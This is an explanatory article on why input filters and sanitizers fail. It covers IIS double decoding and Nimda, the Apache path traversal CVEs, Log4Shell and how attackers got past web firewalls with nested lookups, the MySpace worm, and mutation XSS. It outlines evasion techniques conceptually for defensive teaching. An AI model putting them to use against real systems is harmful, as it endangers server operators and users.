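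They found 817 different sanitizers and could analyze 705 of them, which ran on 1,415 domains. Of those 705 sanitizers, 88 (12.5%) were insecure. Ten of the 88 could no longer be tested because the page was gone or used the text differently. The researchers got code to run past 40 of the remaining 78, the 51.3% reported in their summary. They describe these exploits as automatic there, but four required manual work.

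Some of the other 38 were probably not exploitable in practice. In four cases, for example, code outside the sanitizer stopped the attack. To study the sanitizers themselves, the researchers had also switched off Firefox's automatic encoding of special characters in web addresses, a default in modern browsers that blocks some of these attacks. The 12.5% is therefore a better measure of the share of sanitizers that fail at their own job than of the share of sites that an attacker could have broken into.

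Missing sanitizers were a bigger problem than broken ones. Another 2,372 domains passed text from the web address to a dangerous function without any sanitizer the researchers could detect. The researchers describe these domains as directly exploitable.

Among domains that wrote their own sanitizer, 9.9% had an insecure one, compared with 4.7% for sanitizers loaded from other domains. This fits GitHub's advice to use a well-tested library before attempting a loop.

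Klein and colleagues don't say what share of the faults came from deletion. They print five examples of flawed sanitizers, and in three of them a deletion creates the forbidden text:

- One sanitizer deletes certain HTML tags in a single pass, so a nested tag can leave a new one behind. It then tries to remove leftover brackets and quotation marks, but deletes only the first of each.
- Another deletes the word "alert", which researchers often use to demonstrate XSS, along with quotation marks and parentheses. Nesting the word defeats it. A loop would have removed the word, but an attacker has no need to use that particular function.
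- The last deletes script elements first and all other tags afterwards, so the second deletion can create a script tag when the check for scripts is already over. This one comes from a preliminary study and isn't among the 705.

Klein and colleagues say the last sanitizer would work with its two steps swapped. Swapping them would deal with the script tags in their example, but each step would still run only once, so deleting tags could create new ones of other kinds. Repeating both steps until neither changes the text would remove every tag the patterns recognize.

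The examples illustrate types of mistakes rather than their frequency, so three out of five isn't an estimate of the share. Deletion was also harder to analyze than other operations. When SemAttack worked backwards through several deletions in a row, its calculations could exceed its limits, and the researchers then continued with a single example text instead of the full set.

They also suggest changing JavaScript's replace function so that it replaces every match by default, as in several other languages. This would have the same effect as adding the "global" option everywhere, so it wouldn't prevent recombination.

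## Paths decoded twice: Microsoft IIS in 2001 and Apache in 2021

Even a filter that runs until nothing changes can fail if a later program decodes its output. Two widely used web servers, Microsoft's IIS and the Apache HTTP Server, had this problem twenty years apart. Each checked a file path, decoded it again, and then used the result. The second decoding produced the forbidden "..", even though neither server had deleted anything.

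### Percent-encoding and double encoding

A web address can't contain a space, and some other characters have special meanings in it. For example, "&" separates the parameters of a query. Percent-encoding represents such a character by a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and A to F), so a space becomes "%20" and "&" becomes "%26". CERT/CC's *IIS decodes filenames superfluously after applying security checks* (2001) gives the example "A%20Filename%20With%20Spaces", which a server decodes to "A Filename With Spaces" before it looks for the file. (CERT/CC is a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to internet attacks.)

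An address can also contain codes for ordinary letters and dots, so a server has to decode it before checking it.

The percent sign has its own code, "%25", because a server would otherwise read a literal percent sign as the start of a code. The address of a file called "10%26lemons" therefore has to contain "10%2526lemons", where "%25" stands for the percent sign and "26" is two ordinary digits. A server that decodes this once gets the right name, but one that decodes it twice gets "10&lemons". The example comes from Openwall's *Apache httpd 2.4.50 post mortem* (2021), by the Apache developer Stefan Eissing.

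Encoding text that already contains percent codes is called double encoding. It becomes dangerous when a server decodes twice and runs its check in between. Suppose a server must not open any file with "&" in its name:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| The visitor's request | "10%2526lemons" |
| After the first decoding | "10%26lemons" |
| Check for "&" | None found, so the server accepts the name |
| After the second decoding | "10&lemons" |

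The check was correct for the text it examined, but the file system received different text, so repeating the check at the same point would not have helped. In a path traversal attack, the second decoding produces a step to the parent directory instead of an "&".

MITRE's catalog lists two such mistakes: validating input before canonicalizing it (CWE-180) and decoding the same data twice (CWE-174). A server like the one in the table makes both, since it checks the text before the final decoding. Double decoding is a fault even in a program with no check, because it opens the wrong file for an honest visitor who asks for a file named "10%26lemons".

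### Two flaws in Microsoft's server

In October 2000, Microsoft (2000) announced in bulletin MS00-078 that a "canonicalization error" in IIS let visitors reach files outside the web folders. IIS correctly refused a path that led outside those folders when it was written plainly. According to CERT/CC's *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal via extended unicode* (2000), it accepted the same path when an attacker encoded it with certain Unicode characters. IIS had checked the path before decoding those characters, a mistake catalogued as CWE-180.

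An attacker could open any file on the same drive as the web folders if they knew its name and location. IIS gave the attacker only an anonymous visitor's permissions, but by default these were enough to run most operating system commands once the attacker was outside the web folders. Microsoft warned that an attacker could reformat the hard drive this way.

Microsoft had already released a patch in August for a different flaw, and it happened to fix this one too by treating the malformed address as invalid. Microsoft also told administrators they could find past attacks by searching the server's log for successful requests containing "/../", which IIS should never have allowed.

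Microsoft disclosed the double-decoding flaw on May 14, 2001, in bulletin MS01-026. When a visitor asked IIS to run a program on the server, IIS decoded the request, ran its security checks, and then decoded the request again. Microsoft (2001) called the second decoding "superfluous". An attacker could use it to run programs outside the web folders, with the same rights as in the earlier flaw.

The patch moved the security checks to after all the decoding. This works however many times the server decodes, because the checks examine the final text. Moving the checks wouldn't by itself correct the file names, though. A server that still decoded "10%2526lemons" twice would look for the wrong file, but it would check that file's name before opening it.

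Microsoft had to replace a patch for another flaw in this part of IIS 5.0 because installing it exposed the server to the October 2000 flaw again.

### The Nimda worm

On September 18, 2001, a self-copying program, or worm, called Nimda began to spread across the internet. CERT/CC (2001) reported that Nimda scanned for IIS servers and tried to exploit both flaws. By then the patch for double decoding was four months old, and the patch for the other flaw was more than a year old.

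Nimda also spread through email attachments, shared folders and back doors that earlier worms had left on servers. It added code to the web pages on infected servers so that visitors might download the worm too. CERT/CC advised that the only safe way to recover was to erase the system drive and reinstall the software.

Official figures for Nimda's reach differ. The House Committee on Government Reform's *Information Technology—Essential Yet Vulnerable* (2002) records a hearing held eight days after the outbreak. CERT's director, Richard Pethia, testified there that the first reports came between 8:30 and 9 a.m. and that Nimda had infected more than 100,000 machines by mid-afternoon. The White House's *The National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* says that it "attacked 86,000 computers".

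Neither figure measures how many machines Nimda infected through double decoding, since both may include desktop computers that caught the worm by email and never ran IIS. Pethia testified that users often took months or even years to patch their systems, which helps to explain why the worm could still use old flaws.

### Why Apache decodes in two stages

Apache decodes an address in stages because some of its access rules apply to web addresses and others to folders on the disk. A rule that restricts the address "/private/" must also cover "/pr%69vate/", the same address with the "i" encoded. Apache therefore decodes ordinary characters first and then applies the address rules. It decodes the remaining codes, such as "%20", when it needs the file name.

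This is safe as long as Apache never decodes the same character in both stages. Apache also has to resolve any ".." steps and refuse any path that climbs above the top folder.

Version 2.4.49, released on September 16, 2021, changed how Apache resolved paths and introduced the flaw CVE-2021-41773. Apache turned encoded dots into plain dots but failed to resolve some of the ".." steps they formed, so a path it should have refused could lead to files outside the permitted folders. This was a mistake in canonicalization rather than double decoding, since decoding the path once was enough to produce the dots.

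Apache received a report of the flaw on September 29 and released version 2.4.50 on October 4. Attackers were already using the flaw by October 6, when the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published the alert *Apache Releases Security Update for Apache HTTP Server* (2021).

### The incomplete fix

Version 2.4.50 stopped the attack in the original report, but outside researchers who read the new code soon found another, made possible by two mistakes.

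The first was that Apache accepted a percent sign without two hexadecimal digits after it, which is invalid in a web address. An attacker could follow this stray percent sign with the codes for a digit and a letter. When Apache decoded them, the stray sign, the digit and the letter formed a new percent code for a dot, so the pieces recombined through decoding rather than deletion.

The other mistake was that Apache decoded the new code when it prepared the file path, after some checks had already run and found no dots. For requests to run a program, Apache also skipped a check of the file path that it made for ordinary files. On October 7, *CVE-2021-42013* (Eissing, 2021) reported that the earlier fix was insufficient and that the flaw could let attackers run programs on the server. Apache released version 2.4.51 the same day.

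Version 2.4.51 corrected both mistakes. Apache now returns an error if a request contains a stray percent sign, and the later decoding no longer decodes characters that the earlier one handles. The change notes, which openSUSE (2021) reproduced in its package, mention a new function "for better decoding control". If an attacker encodes the percent sign correctly, Apache looks for a folder literally named "%2E%2E" ("%2E" is the code for a dot) and doesn't find one.

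The developers also considered undoing the change from 2.4.49 altogether. They decided against it because they wanted to keep related improvements and didn't want a central part of the server to become code that nobody dared to touch. Instead, they added tests for these cases.

### Which Apache servers were exposed

Only versions 2.4.49 and 2.4.50 had these flaws, and an attack also depended on how the administrator had configured the server:

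- The server had to use Alias or a similar directive, which makes a folder elsewhere on the disk available under a web address. Without one, another part of Apache refused any path that led above the main web folder.
- The folder that the attacker wanted to reach had to lack the protection of the usual default rule, "Require all denied". This rule blocks access to the whole disk except for folders that the administrator has opened.
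- To run programs, the attacker also needed the server to allow CGI scripts in the aliased folder. CGI is a way for a web server to answer a request by running a program.

Most Linux distributions the Apache team checked included the default rule. Openwall's post mortem therefore argues that the flaws affected far fewer servers than media reports suggested. This is compatible with CISA's warning, since attackers can scan the internet for servers that lack the rule. Neither source estimates how many servers attackers broke into.

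The default rule worked because Apache applied it to the final file path, after all decoding. Microsoft's 2001 patch moved the IIS checks to after decoding as well.

Apache has had other encoding flaws since then. In July 2024 it fixed one that could make the server forward incorrectly encoded addresses to other servers behind it, which might let an attacker bypass a login. Another involved encoded question marks in rules that rewrite addresses. After that fix, some existing rules stop working unless the administrator sets an option whose name begins with "Unsafe".

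### Decoding once or until nothing changes

If a program decodes a path exactly once, then checks and uses the result, an attacker gains nothing by encoding the path twice, because the program treats the remaining percent codes as ordinary characters in a file name.

The method fails if a later program decodes the text again. For example, a server at the edge of a network might decode an address and pass the result to a second server, which also decodes it, as any web server would. The first server can prevent this by re-encoding the address before passing it on.

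A developer who doesn't trust the later programs might instead decode repeatedly until nothing changes, as in the loop that deletes forbidden words. This loop also always ends, because each decoding shortens the text by replacing three characters with one. The final text contains no valid percent codes, so if IIS had run such a loop before its checks in 2001, the superfluous decoding would have changed nothing.

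But the loop can't tell a percent code from ordinary text that looks like one:

| Text in the address | Decoded once | Decoded until nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| "reports%202021.txt" | "reports 2021.txt" | "reports 2021.txt" |
| "10%2526lemons" | "10%26lemons" | "10&lemons" |
| "100%25beef" | "100%beef" | "100¾ef" |

The "100%beef" in the last row is an ordinary product name whose percent sign the browser has correctly encoded once. The first decoding restores the name, but the loop decodes it again because "b" and "e" are both hexadecimal digits, which makes "%be" a valid code. In Latin-1, an older character set for Western European languages, that code stands for "¾". In UTF-8, which most websites use today, it is not a valid character on its own, so the visitor might get an error instead.

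The damage is permanent, because "10&lemons" could have come from a name containing either "&" or "%26". If files with both names exist, the decoding loop makes one of them unreachable and delivers the other in its place. This loop can damage any text that contains a percent sign, including text that no rule forbids, while the loop that deletes "cat" damages legitimate text only where that word appears or forms after a deletion.

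The loop also covers only the encoding it was written for. It would not have stopped the attack on IIS in 2000 unless its decoder had handled the malformed Unicode characters.

A safer compromise is to decode once, then decode a copy of the result as a test and reject the request if the copy changes. This would turn away the visitor looking for "100%beef", but it would never open the wrong file. It suits a site whose file names never contain percent signs, but not a search box, where people may well type them.

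## Log4Shell: log messages expanded and then acted on

A percent code always stands for the same value, but some programs also replace placeholders with values they look up at that moment, which can be any length and come from another computer. Log4j, a free Java logging library, did this with the messages it logged. In December 2021 it became public that an attacker could run code on a server just by getting it to log a certain kind of text. The flaw is CVE-2021-44228, commonly called Log4Shell.

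### What lookups did

Programs log events such as failed logins and page requests so that their operators can find faults later. Log4j's placeholders, called lookups, start with a dollar sign and an opening brace. For example, `${java:version}` stands for the version of Java on the server. Apache Software Foundation's *Lookups*, the manual page on the subject, also lists lookups that insert the date, read a setting from the operating system or convert text to lower case. (The foundation supports Log4j as well as the Apache web server.)

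Lookups can be nested. In the manual's example, `${lower:${sys:appname}}`, Log4j first fetches the application's name from a Java setting and then converts it to lower case.

Lookups are useful in Log4j's configuration file, which the server's administrator controls. But Log4j also expanded any lookup it found in a logged message, and messages often contain text from strangers. A website may log visitors' search terms, or the browser name that each visitor's computer sends.

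One kind of lookup fetched values through JNDI, a Java interface for finding data and program objects by name, including on other computers. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a member of the public requested this feature in July 2013 and supplied the code for it. The volunteers who maintain Log4j accepted it that month. (The Board was a US government panel, and this was its first review.)

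### From a log message to running code

An attack went through four steps:

1. The attacker sent the server a text containing a JNDI lookup with the address of the attacker's own computer. The application passed the text to Log4j as part of a message.
2. Log4j found the lookup and expanded it by asking JNDI for the object at that address.
3. JNDI contacted the attacker's computer, usually through LDAP, a protocol for querying directories, and received a reply that led to a Java object.
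4. Java loaded the object's code and ran it on the server.

The attacker needed no password, and nobody at the targeted organization had to click on anything. The flaw therefore received a severity score of 10 out of 10.

Log4j's developers had deliberately written it to expand lookups and fetch objects, whereas IIS had decoded paths a second time by mistake. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood JNDI's risks could have found the problem in 2013, but the volunteers lacked the resources for one. Log4j's developers told the Board that automated security tests would not have caught the problem. Two researchers had shown at a 2016 security conference how attackers could run code through JNDI lookups, five years before anyone reported the flaw in Log4j.

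An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on November 24, 2021. Log4j's developers work in public, so outsiders could see them discussing a fix from November 29 on. Details spread on social media on December 9, a day before the fixed version came out. Graham-Cumming and Martinho's *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure* reports that Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, saw the first attempted attack nine minutes after disclosure. By December 12, Cloudflare was blocking an average of 27,439 requests per minute. Many such requests came from security researchers looking for vulnerable servers, and the Board found that defenders had trouble telling them from attackers.

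### Why web firewalls missed the text

Many organizations couldn't update Log4j immediately, so they relied on web application firewalls, which examine requests before they reach a website and drop any that match a known attack. The first attacks on Log4j all contained the few characters that begin a JNDI lookup, so firewalls stopped them with a simple search for those characters.

Attackers soon began to write some of the characters in the JNDI lookup as nested lookups. The firewall searched the request for the original string and didn't find it. Log4j then expanded the inner lookups, which completed the JNDI lookup, and expanded that too. In *A Log4j Retrospective Part 3*, Gero (2022), who works for the firewall vendor Akamai, describes a cat-and-mouse game in which attackers changed their text each time a firewall began to block it.

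This was a decode-then-execute chain spread over two programs. The firewall checked the text, then Log4j expanded it and acted on it. Repeating the firewall's search would not have helped because the blocked string didn't exist until Log4j expanded the text.

In principle, the firewall could have put the text into standard form before searching it. Graham-Cumming and Martinho note that any capable firewall can do this for percent codes. Lookups are much harder because the result can depend on the settings of the server that logs the message. To be sure of getting the same text as each server behind it, a firewall would need to run Log4j with that server's settings.

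Cloudflare's engineers suggested treating every "${" as suspicious instead. Nested lookups can hide the letters that follow, but Log4j won't expand anything unless the outermost lookup starts with those two characters. This approach would also flag harmless text that contains "${", such as a forum post about programming.

Cloudflare also sends its customers logs of their web traffic, which could trigger the flaw if the customer processed them with Log4j. Cloudflare offered to replace "${" with "x{" in these logs. A single pass is enough because the "x" separates any earlier dollar sign from the brace.

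Even a perfect web firewall would have protected only part of a system, because Log4j also logs text that arrives by other routes. Gero saw a growing number of attempts through DNS, which translates website names into network addresses, and called updating Log4j the only true solution.

### Three repairs in eight days

Log4j's developers needed three releases between December 10 and December 18 to deal with lookups in logged text. Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities* records what each one changed:

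| Version | What changed | What attackers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | Log4j no longer expanded lookups in messages by default, and JNDI could by default contact only the server itself | Run code on servers with certain configurations (CVE-2021-45046) |
| 2.16.0 | The developers removed message lookups altogether and turned JNDI off by default | Crash servers with certain configurations (CVE-2021-45105) |
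| 2.17.0 | Log4j stopped expanding lookups inside values that come from logged data | Run code, but only with permission to edit the logging configuration (CVE-2021-44832, fixed in 2.17.1) |

The first repair was incomplete because an attacker's text could reach Log4j by routes other than log messages. Applications can also store details such as the user's login name in a table called the Thread Context Map. An administrator can include the name on every line of the log by putting a lookup for it in the configuration. Log4j replaced that lookup with the login name and then expanded any lookup inside the name, so an attacker could supply a lookup by choosing a login name that contained one.

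At first the developers thought an attacker could use this only to disrupt a server, and rated it 3.7 out of 10. Outside researchers then found ways around the limit on JNDI's connections and ran code on several operating systems, so the rating rose to 9.0.

The foundation also had to withdraw some of its early advice. It had told users who couldn't update that they could switch off message lookups with a setting, but the setting didn't cover every way that applications passed text to Log4j. In January 2022, Gero still recommended the setting to reduce the danger for anyone waiting to update. This was a reasonable stopgap, but it left some servers open to attack. The foundation instead recommended deleting the JNDI lookup from the library. This prevented the remote code from loading, though attackers could still use other lookups to crash the program or copy private data into the logs.

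Version 2.17.0 dealt with the cause. *Document changes to lookups in 2.17.0* (Kozak, 2021) added the new rule to Log4j's documentation. Log4j still expands nested lookups when it reads its configuration, because no user's text is present then. When it processes a logged event, it expands the lookups that the administrator wrote but not any lookups in the resulting values. In an example from the Apache Software Foundation's *2.17.0-interpolation.md*, the configuration tells Log4j to put each message in lower case. "Hello, World!" becomes "hello, world!", while the message `${java:version}` is unchanged.

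This resembles decoding a path exactly once, and it helps honest users in a similar way. A log should show what a visitor sent, and according to the explanation, any difference is a very serious bug even if nobody exploits it.

The new rule broke some existing configurations, which administrators had to rewrite. According to the explanation, Log4j would ideally store trusted lookups and users' text as different types of data, so that it never had to search a string for lookups. The developers considered that too big a change for such a widely used library.

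A newer list from the Apache Software Foundation gives 2.17.0 as the first safe version for all three flaws, including the original one. (Separate releases cover older versions of Java.)

### Expansion that never ends

CVE-2021-45105, the flaw that 2.17.0 fixed, shows that repeated expansion, unlike repeated deletion, may never end. Deletion must end because every pass that changes the text shortens it. Expansion can make the text longer, and the new text can contain another placeholder.

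Suppose the placeholder NAME has the value "(NAME)". Expanding it once gives "(NAME)", expanding it again gives "((NAME))", and so on forever. If the value is "NAME", expansion never changes the text. In that case, a loop that stops when a pass changes nothing would end, but a loop that runs until no placeholders remain would not.

An attacker could crash a program that used Log4j by storing a value that contained a lookup for itself. To expand the value, Log4j's substitution function called itself, found the same lookup and called itself again. Each unfinished call took up memory, until the program had no room for more calls.

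To guard against this, Log4j kept a list of the lookups it was still expanding and raised an error if one of them came up again. But *CVE-2021-45105* (Lederfein, 2021) explains that the function didn't pass the list on when it called itself to expand a value, so each of those calls started with an empty list and didn't detect the repetition. Even when the safeguard worked, the error prevented Log4j from writing the line to the log. Version 2.17.0 always passes the list on and no longer expands values from logged data.

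With a complete list, expansion always ends if the number of placeholders is finite and each has a fixed value. No placeholder can appear twice in the same chain, so with k placeholders a chain has at most k steps.

The result can still be enormous. If there are nine placeholders, where each of the first eight stands for ten copies of the next and the last stands for ten copies of a word, the first expands to a billion words. Attackers can use this trick, known as "Billion Laughs", against programs that read XML, a common data format that has its own placeholders. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* includes a recent example in a Java library for XML.

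Another safeguard is to limit the depth of nesting. On December 19, 2021, Stig Rohde Døssing asked on Log4j's mailing list why nested lookups existed and whether three or five levels might be enough. Goers (2021), one of the maintainers, replied that he had used nested lookups to give test and production systems different settings. He agreed that even a limit of ten would prevent many problems. The developers marked Døssing's proposal, *Limit string interpolation recursion level*, as completed for version 2.17.2. A depth limit guarantees that expansion ends, but a limit of ten levels would still allow the nine placeholders that produce a billion words.

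### How many systems were affected

Nobody knows how many systems were vulnerable, partly because Log4j is free and its developers keep no list of users. The Board refers to hundreds of millions of potentially affected devices. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours, roughly 16 years of full-time work for one person, protecting its own networks.

Attackers did less damage than many experts had predicted. As of its July 2022 report, the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, but it cautioned that many organizations didn't record such attacks and that reporting was largely voluntary. It called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

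Later figures support that forecast. Sonatype, a software security company, analyzed downloads from Maven Central, the main public collection of Java libraries. In 2022, 40% of Log4j downloads were of vulnerable versions, according to SC Media's *vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. The share had fallen to 13% almost three years after disclosure and was still about 13% in 2025, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads. Among the ten countries with the most developers, the share ranged from 8% in France and Brazil to 29% in India.

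These figures count downloads rather than programs in use, and one automated system can download the same file many times. The share is lower when applications are counted. ITPro's *Log4j* reports that in 2023 the security company Veracode examined 38,278 applications containing Log4j and found that 2.8%, or about 1,070, used a version with Log4Shell. ITPro's headline of nearly 4,000 vulnerable organizations is misleading, because 3,866 is the number of organizations that had any of the 38,278 applications, vulnerable or not.

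Sonatype attributes the remaining downloads mainly to neglect. Developers often choose a version once and never revisit it, and many use Log4j without knowing it because another library includes it.

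## Browsers that read a page differently from the filter

The web servers IIS and Apache made mistakes in decoding paths, even though the rules are fairly simple. It is much harder to predict how a browser will read HTML, because browsers try to repair pages full of mistakes, and for many years each browser did this in its own way. A page can therefore pass a filter and still contain a script once a browser has read it.

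### The MySpace worm

On October 4, 2005, Samy Kamkar put a script into his profile on MySpace, then the world's most popular social network. When a logged-in user opened the profile, the script added Kamkar to that user's friends and "heroes" and copied itself into the user's own profile, where it could infect the next visitor. *Cross-Site Scripting Worms & Viruses* (Grossman, 2007) reports that the worm altered more than a million profiles overnight and that MySpace had to shut down the site to stop it. By comparison, the Code Red worm of 2001 infected about 359,000 computers in its first day.

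MySpace let users decorate their profiles with HTML, but it allowed only a few tags and deleted certain words wherever they appeared. Kamkar explained how he got around this in an account that he published after MySpace had fixed the problem. Alibaba Cloud's *Technical explanation of The MySpace Worm* reproduces it. He relied mainly on three things:

- MySpace blocked script tags, but some browsers also ran JavaScript that they found in style settings, such as the one for a background image.
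- MySpace deleted the word "javascript", which the style setting needed. Some browsers ignored a line break in the middle of the word, so Kamkar put one there.
- MySpace deleted words that the script needed once it was running, such as "innerHTML", the JavaScript property that holds part of a page as HTML text. Kamkar stored the word in two halves, which the script joined when it ran.

MySpace also deleted quotation marks that followed a backslash, so the script created its quotation marks from their character number.

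Running MySpace's word filter again would have changed nothing, because the split forms of the words weren't on its list. The browser joined the halves of "javascript" by skipping the line break, and the script joined the halves of "innerHTML" itself. MySpace could have caught the first by removing all line breaks before searching, a simple form of canonicalization. But a script can build a word in endless ways, and no general method can predict what text an arbitrary program will produce, so the word list was of little use once a script could run. The filter had to stop the script from starting, for example by allowing only style settings known to be harmless.

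### A loop that leaves a script behind

GitHub's *Bad HTML filtering regexp* describes a CodeQL rule for filters whose patterns don't match everything a browser accepts. Its Ruby example deletes script elements repeatedly until the text stops changing, so it would have removed the nested tags that defeated WEBsweeper.

The pattern matches an opening script tag, any text, and then exactly `</script>`. But browsers also accept `</script foo="bar">` as the end of a script, even though the extra text is an error. The pattern doesn't match a script that ends this way, so the first pass changes nothing and the loop stops, leaving the script in place. The proof about deletion loops still holds, because it covers only text that the filter recognizes.

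The same pattern misses tags in capital letters, which browsers treat the same as lowercase ones. On a page with two scripts, it also deletes any ordinary text between them, because it matches everything from the start of the first script to the end of the last. A developer could fix these faults one at a time, but GitHub notes that regular expressions can't parse HTML in general.

### Internet Explorer's filter made safe pages unsafe

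In 2008 Microsoft announced an XSS filter built into Internet Explorer 8. It was meant to block reflected XSS, in which a website copies part of a request, such as a search term, into its reply. An attacker puts a script in a link to the site, and the script runs in the browser of anyone who follows the link.

According to Microsoft's *IE 8 XSS Filter Architecture / Implementation* (2008), the filter first searched the request for text that looked like a script and made a pattern from each match, then searched the site's reply for those patterns. Websites often change punctuation when they copy text, so each punctuation mark in a pattern could match up to ten characters of any kind. If the filter found a match in the reply, it replaced one or more characters with "#". For example, it changed the "r" in a script tag to "#", so the browser no longer recognized the tag.

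The filter inserted a marker instead of deleting text, so it didn't join the pieces on either side. But it could still damage the page because it couldn't distinguish text that came from the request from matching text that was already on the page. An attacker could copy part of a safe page into a link, and the filter would then alter the page's code.

Bates, Barth and Jackson (2010), in *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters*, used this method against Facebook. Facebook ran small programs from other companies inside its pages and used a style sheet to confine each one to a box. The researchers made the filter damage the style sheet, which let such a program cover the page with a fake login form under Facebook's real address.

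Attackers could also get a script to run. A site might put a visitor's text between quotation marks inside a tag, where the browser treats it as data. If the filter replaces one of those marks, the browser looks for the end of the data elsewhere, and some of the visitor's text can become part of the tag. Microsoft had warned in its 2008 description that altering quotation marks could be abused in this way. Its filter left them alone, but the filter's other changes to tags turned out to be dangerous too.

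Eduardo Vela Nava and David Lindsay presented several such attacks at Black Hat Europe in April 2010. Dark Reading's *IE 8 Security Features Could Be Turned Against Users, Researchers Say* quotes Lindsay on the irony of using a security filter to attack "sites that take security seriously". Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers reveal Internet Explorer 8 XSS filtering flaw* reports that the affected sites included Google, Wikipedia, Twitter and Microsoft's Bing. A second pass could not have undone the damage, and the parts of the filter that BEK analyzed were idempotent anyway.

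### How browser makers responded

By November 2009, Google was sending its pages with an instruction that switched the filter off, as Willison (2009) noted in *22nd November 2009*. Microsoft fixed the main flaw in January 2010 and made further changes in March. Ross (2010), in *Guidance on Internet Explorer XSS Filter*, announced another update for June to stop attacks that broke out of a script already on the page. He said real sites with this remaining problem were hard to find, and that the filter's benefits outweighed its risks in most cases. One of the two researchers agreed in a comment on Slashdot (2010) that the remaining case was very rare.

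Google's Chrome browser adopted a different design, which Bates and colleagues had developed. Its filter, XSS Auditor, examined scripts after the browser had parsed the page but before it ran them. The filter therefore didn't have to predict what the browser would treat as a script, and it could block a script without changing the text around it.

XSS Auditor still couldn't determine whether a script had come from the request, so an attacker could make it disable one of the site's own scripts. Blocking the whole page avoided this but let attackers work out private text, as Eric Lawrence of Microsoft explains in text/plain's *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* (2018). An attacker could load someone else's page in a frame and put a guess about its contents in the address. If the filter blocked the page, the attacker knew the guess was right, and could uncover more of the text by repeating this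 with new guesses.

Chrome's developers once changed the XSSAuditor's default from blocking the page to removing the suspicious parts. Braun argued in *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack* that removing them was more dangerous.

Browser makers eventually abandoned these filters. Microsoft removed its filter from Edge, the successor to Internet Explorer, in October 2018. An update that April had accidentally reversed the filter's behavior, so that it checked links within a site and ignored links from other sites. While dealing with the resulting bug reports, the team concluded that the filter's drawbacks had long outweighed its benefits.

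Chrome followed in 2019. Sepez (2019), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, gave reasons including numerous bypasses, broken websites and leaks of information, and added, "Once detected, there's nothing good to do." In 2021, Apple's Brent Fulgham announced the removal of the same feature from WebKit, Safari's engine. Firefox never had such a filter.

### Harmless text that changes when the browser rewrites it

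Many sanitizers parse HTML into a tree of nested elements rather than searching it with patterns. They remove the dangerous parts, then convert the tree back to text. Browsers use the same kind of tree, called the Document Object Model (DOM).

The weakness of this method is that the browser has to parse the sanitizer's output and may build a different tree from the sanitizer's. The HTML standard warns that writing out a tree and parsing the result may not give back the original tree. If the new tree contains a script that the old one didn't, the result is mutation XSS, or mXSS.

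*mXSS Attacks* (Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term mXSS for cases in which the browser itself changes the text. Its main example is webmail. An attacker sends an email with the dangerous text where it does nothing, such as in a style setting or an image description. The mail service's sanitizer correctly finds no script, and the recipient can read the email safely. But when the recipient clicks "Reply", the service uses innerHTML to copy the email into the reply. The browser writes its tree out as text, with small changes, and the dangerous part becomes a script when the browser parses that text again.

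The earliest known case, which Hasegawa analyzed in 2007, depended on how one browser handled quotation marks. The browser dropped the quotation marks around a value when its rules didn't require them, and it also accepted backticks as quotation marks. If a value started with two backticks, the browser wrote it out without the real quotation marks. When it parsed the text again, it treated the backticks as an empty value and the rest as a new attribute, which could contain a script. As with the filter that deletes "cat", removing characters created the danger, but here the browser removed them after the sanitizer had finished.

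Heiderich and colleagues found six more types, all of which let an attacker encode the text several times. The browser removed one layer of encoding each time the page read innerHTML and parsed the result. A sanitizer that checked the effect of one round could therefore miss a script that appeared only after two or three. This resembles the double encoding that IIS failed to handle, except that the number of decodings depends on what the user clicks.

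Nearly all the webmail services examined were vulnerable, including Hotmail and Yahoo! Mail, and so was every sanitizer tested. The number of other sites at risk is harder to estimate, because about a third of the 10,000 most popular sites used innerHTML in a way that could make the browser change the markup, but only those that did so with text from users could be attacked.

The researchers persuaded browser makers to correct several of these faults. They also suggested that sanitizers add a space to the end of values containing a backtick, since this made the browser keep the quotation marks. Such rules work only for changes already discovered, and a sanitizer would have to imitate every major browser to catch the rest.

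### Sanitizers that build the wrong tree

Mutation XSS no longer requires a fault in the browser. The sanitizer parses the input first and the browser parses the result again, so any difference between their parsers can let an attack through. Klein and Johns call these differences parsing differentials in *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024).

The differences arise easily because the rules are complicated. If a page puts a general-purpose "div" element directly inside a table, for example, the browser moves it in front of the table. Mathematical formulas have rules of their own, and Klein and Johns use these to show how a forbidden tag can get through:

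1. **Parse.** The input contains a formula, with a frame inside it and a forbidden tag inside the frame. In ordinary HTML everything inside a frame is plain text. The sanitizer doesn't know that formulas have different rules, so it records the forbidden tag as text.
2. **Clean.** The sanitizer removes forbidden tags from its tree. It keeps this one because it isn't a tag in that tree.
3. **Write out.** The sanitizer turns the tree back into HTML and copies the supposed text unchanged.
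4. **Parse again.** The browser applies the rules for formulas, under which the contents of the frame are tags. It finds the forbidden tag, closes the formula and adds the tag to the page, where it can run a script.

The pieces were in the input from the start, and nothing joined them. Running this sanitizer again wouldn't help, because it would make the same mistake about the frame.

To find out how common such mistakes are, Klein and Johns tested 11 sanitizers written for PHP, Ruby, Java, JavaScript and .NET. They picked 47 tags with awkward parsing rules and wrote a program that surrounded a simple script with random combinations of them, making up to 25 changes per input. They ran each input through the sanitizers and opened the results in Chromium, Firefox and WebKit.

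All 11 sanitizers removed harmless content because of parsing mistakes, and the program found ways past nine of them. Klein and Johns chose only well-known kinds of script, which every sanitizer should recognize, so the failures mostly reflect parsing mistakes rather than gaps in a list of forbidden tags. The study doesn't show how many websites an attacker could break into, because that also depends on which tags each site allows.

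Even a sanitizer that followed the HTML standard perfectly could fail, because browsers sometimes depart from it. The correct parse tree also depends on where the text will go on the page. A sanitizer on a server usually has no information about the visitor's browser or the text's position, and it has to return text because servers send web pages as text.

### Cleaning the tree that the browser will use

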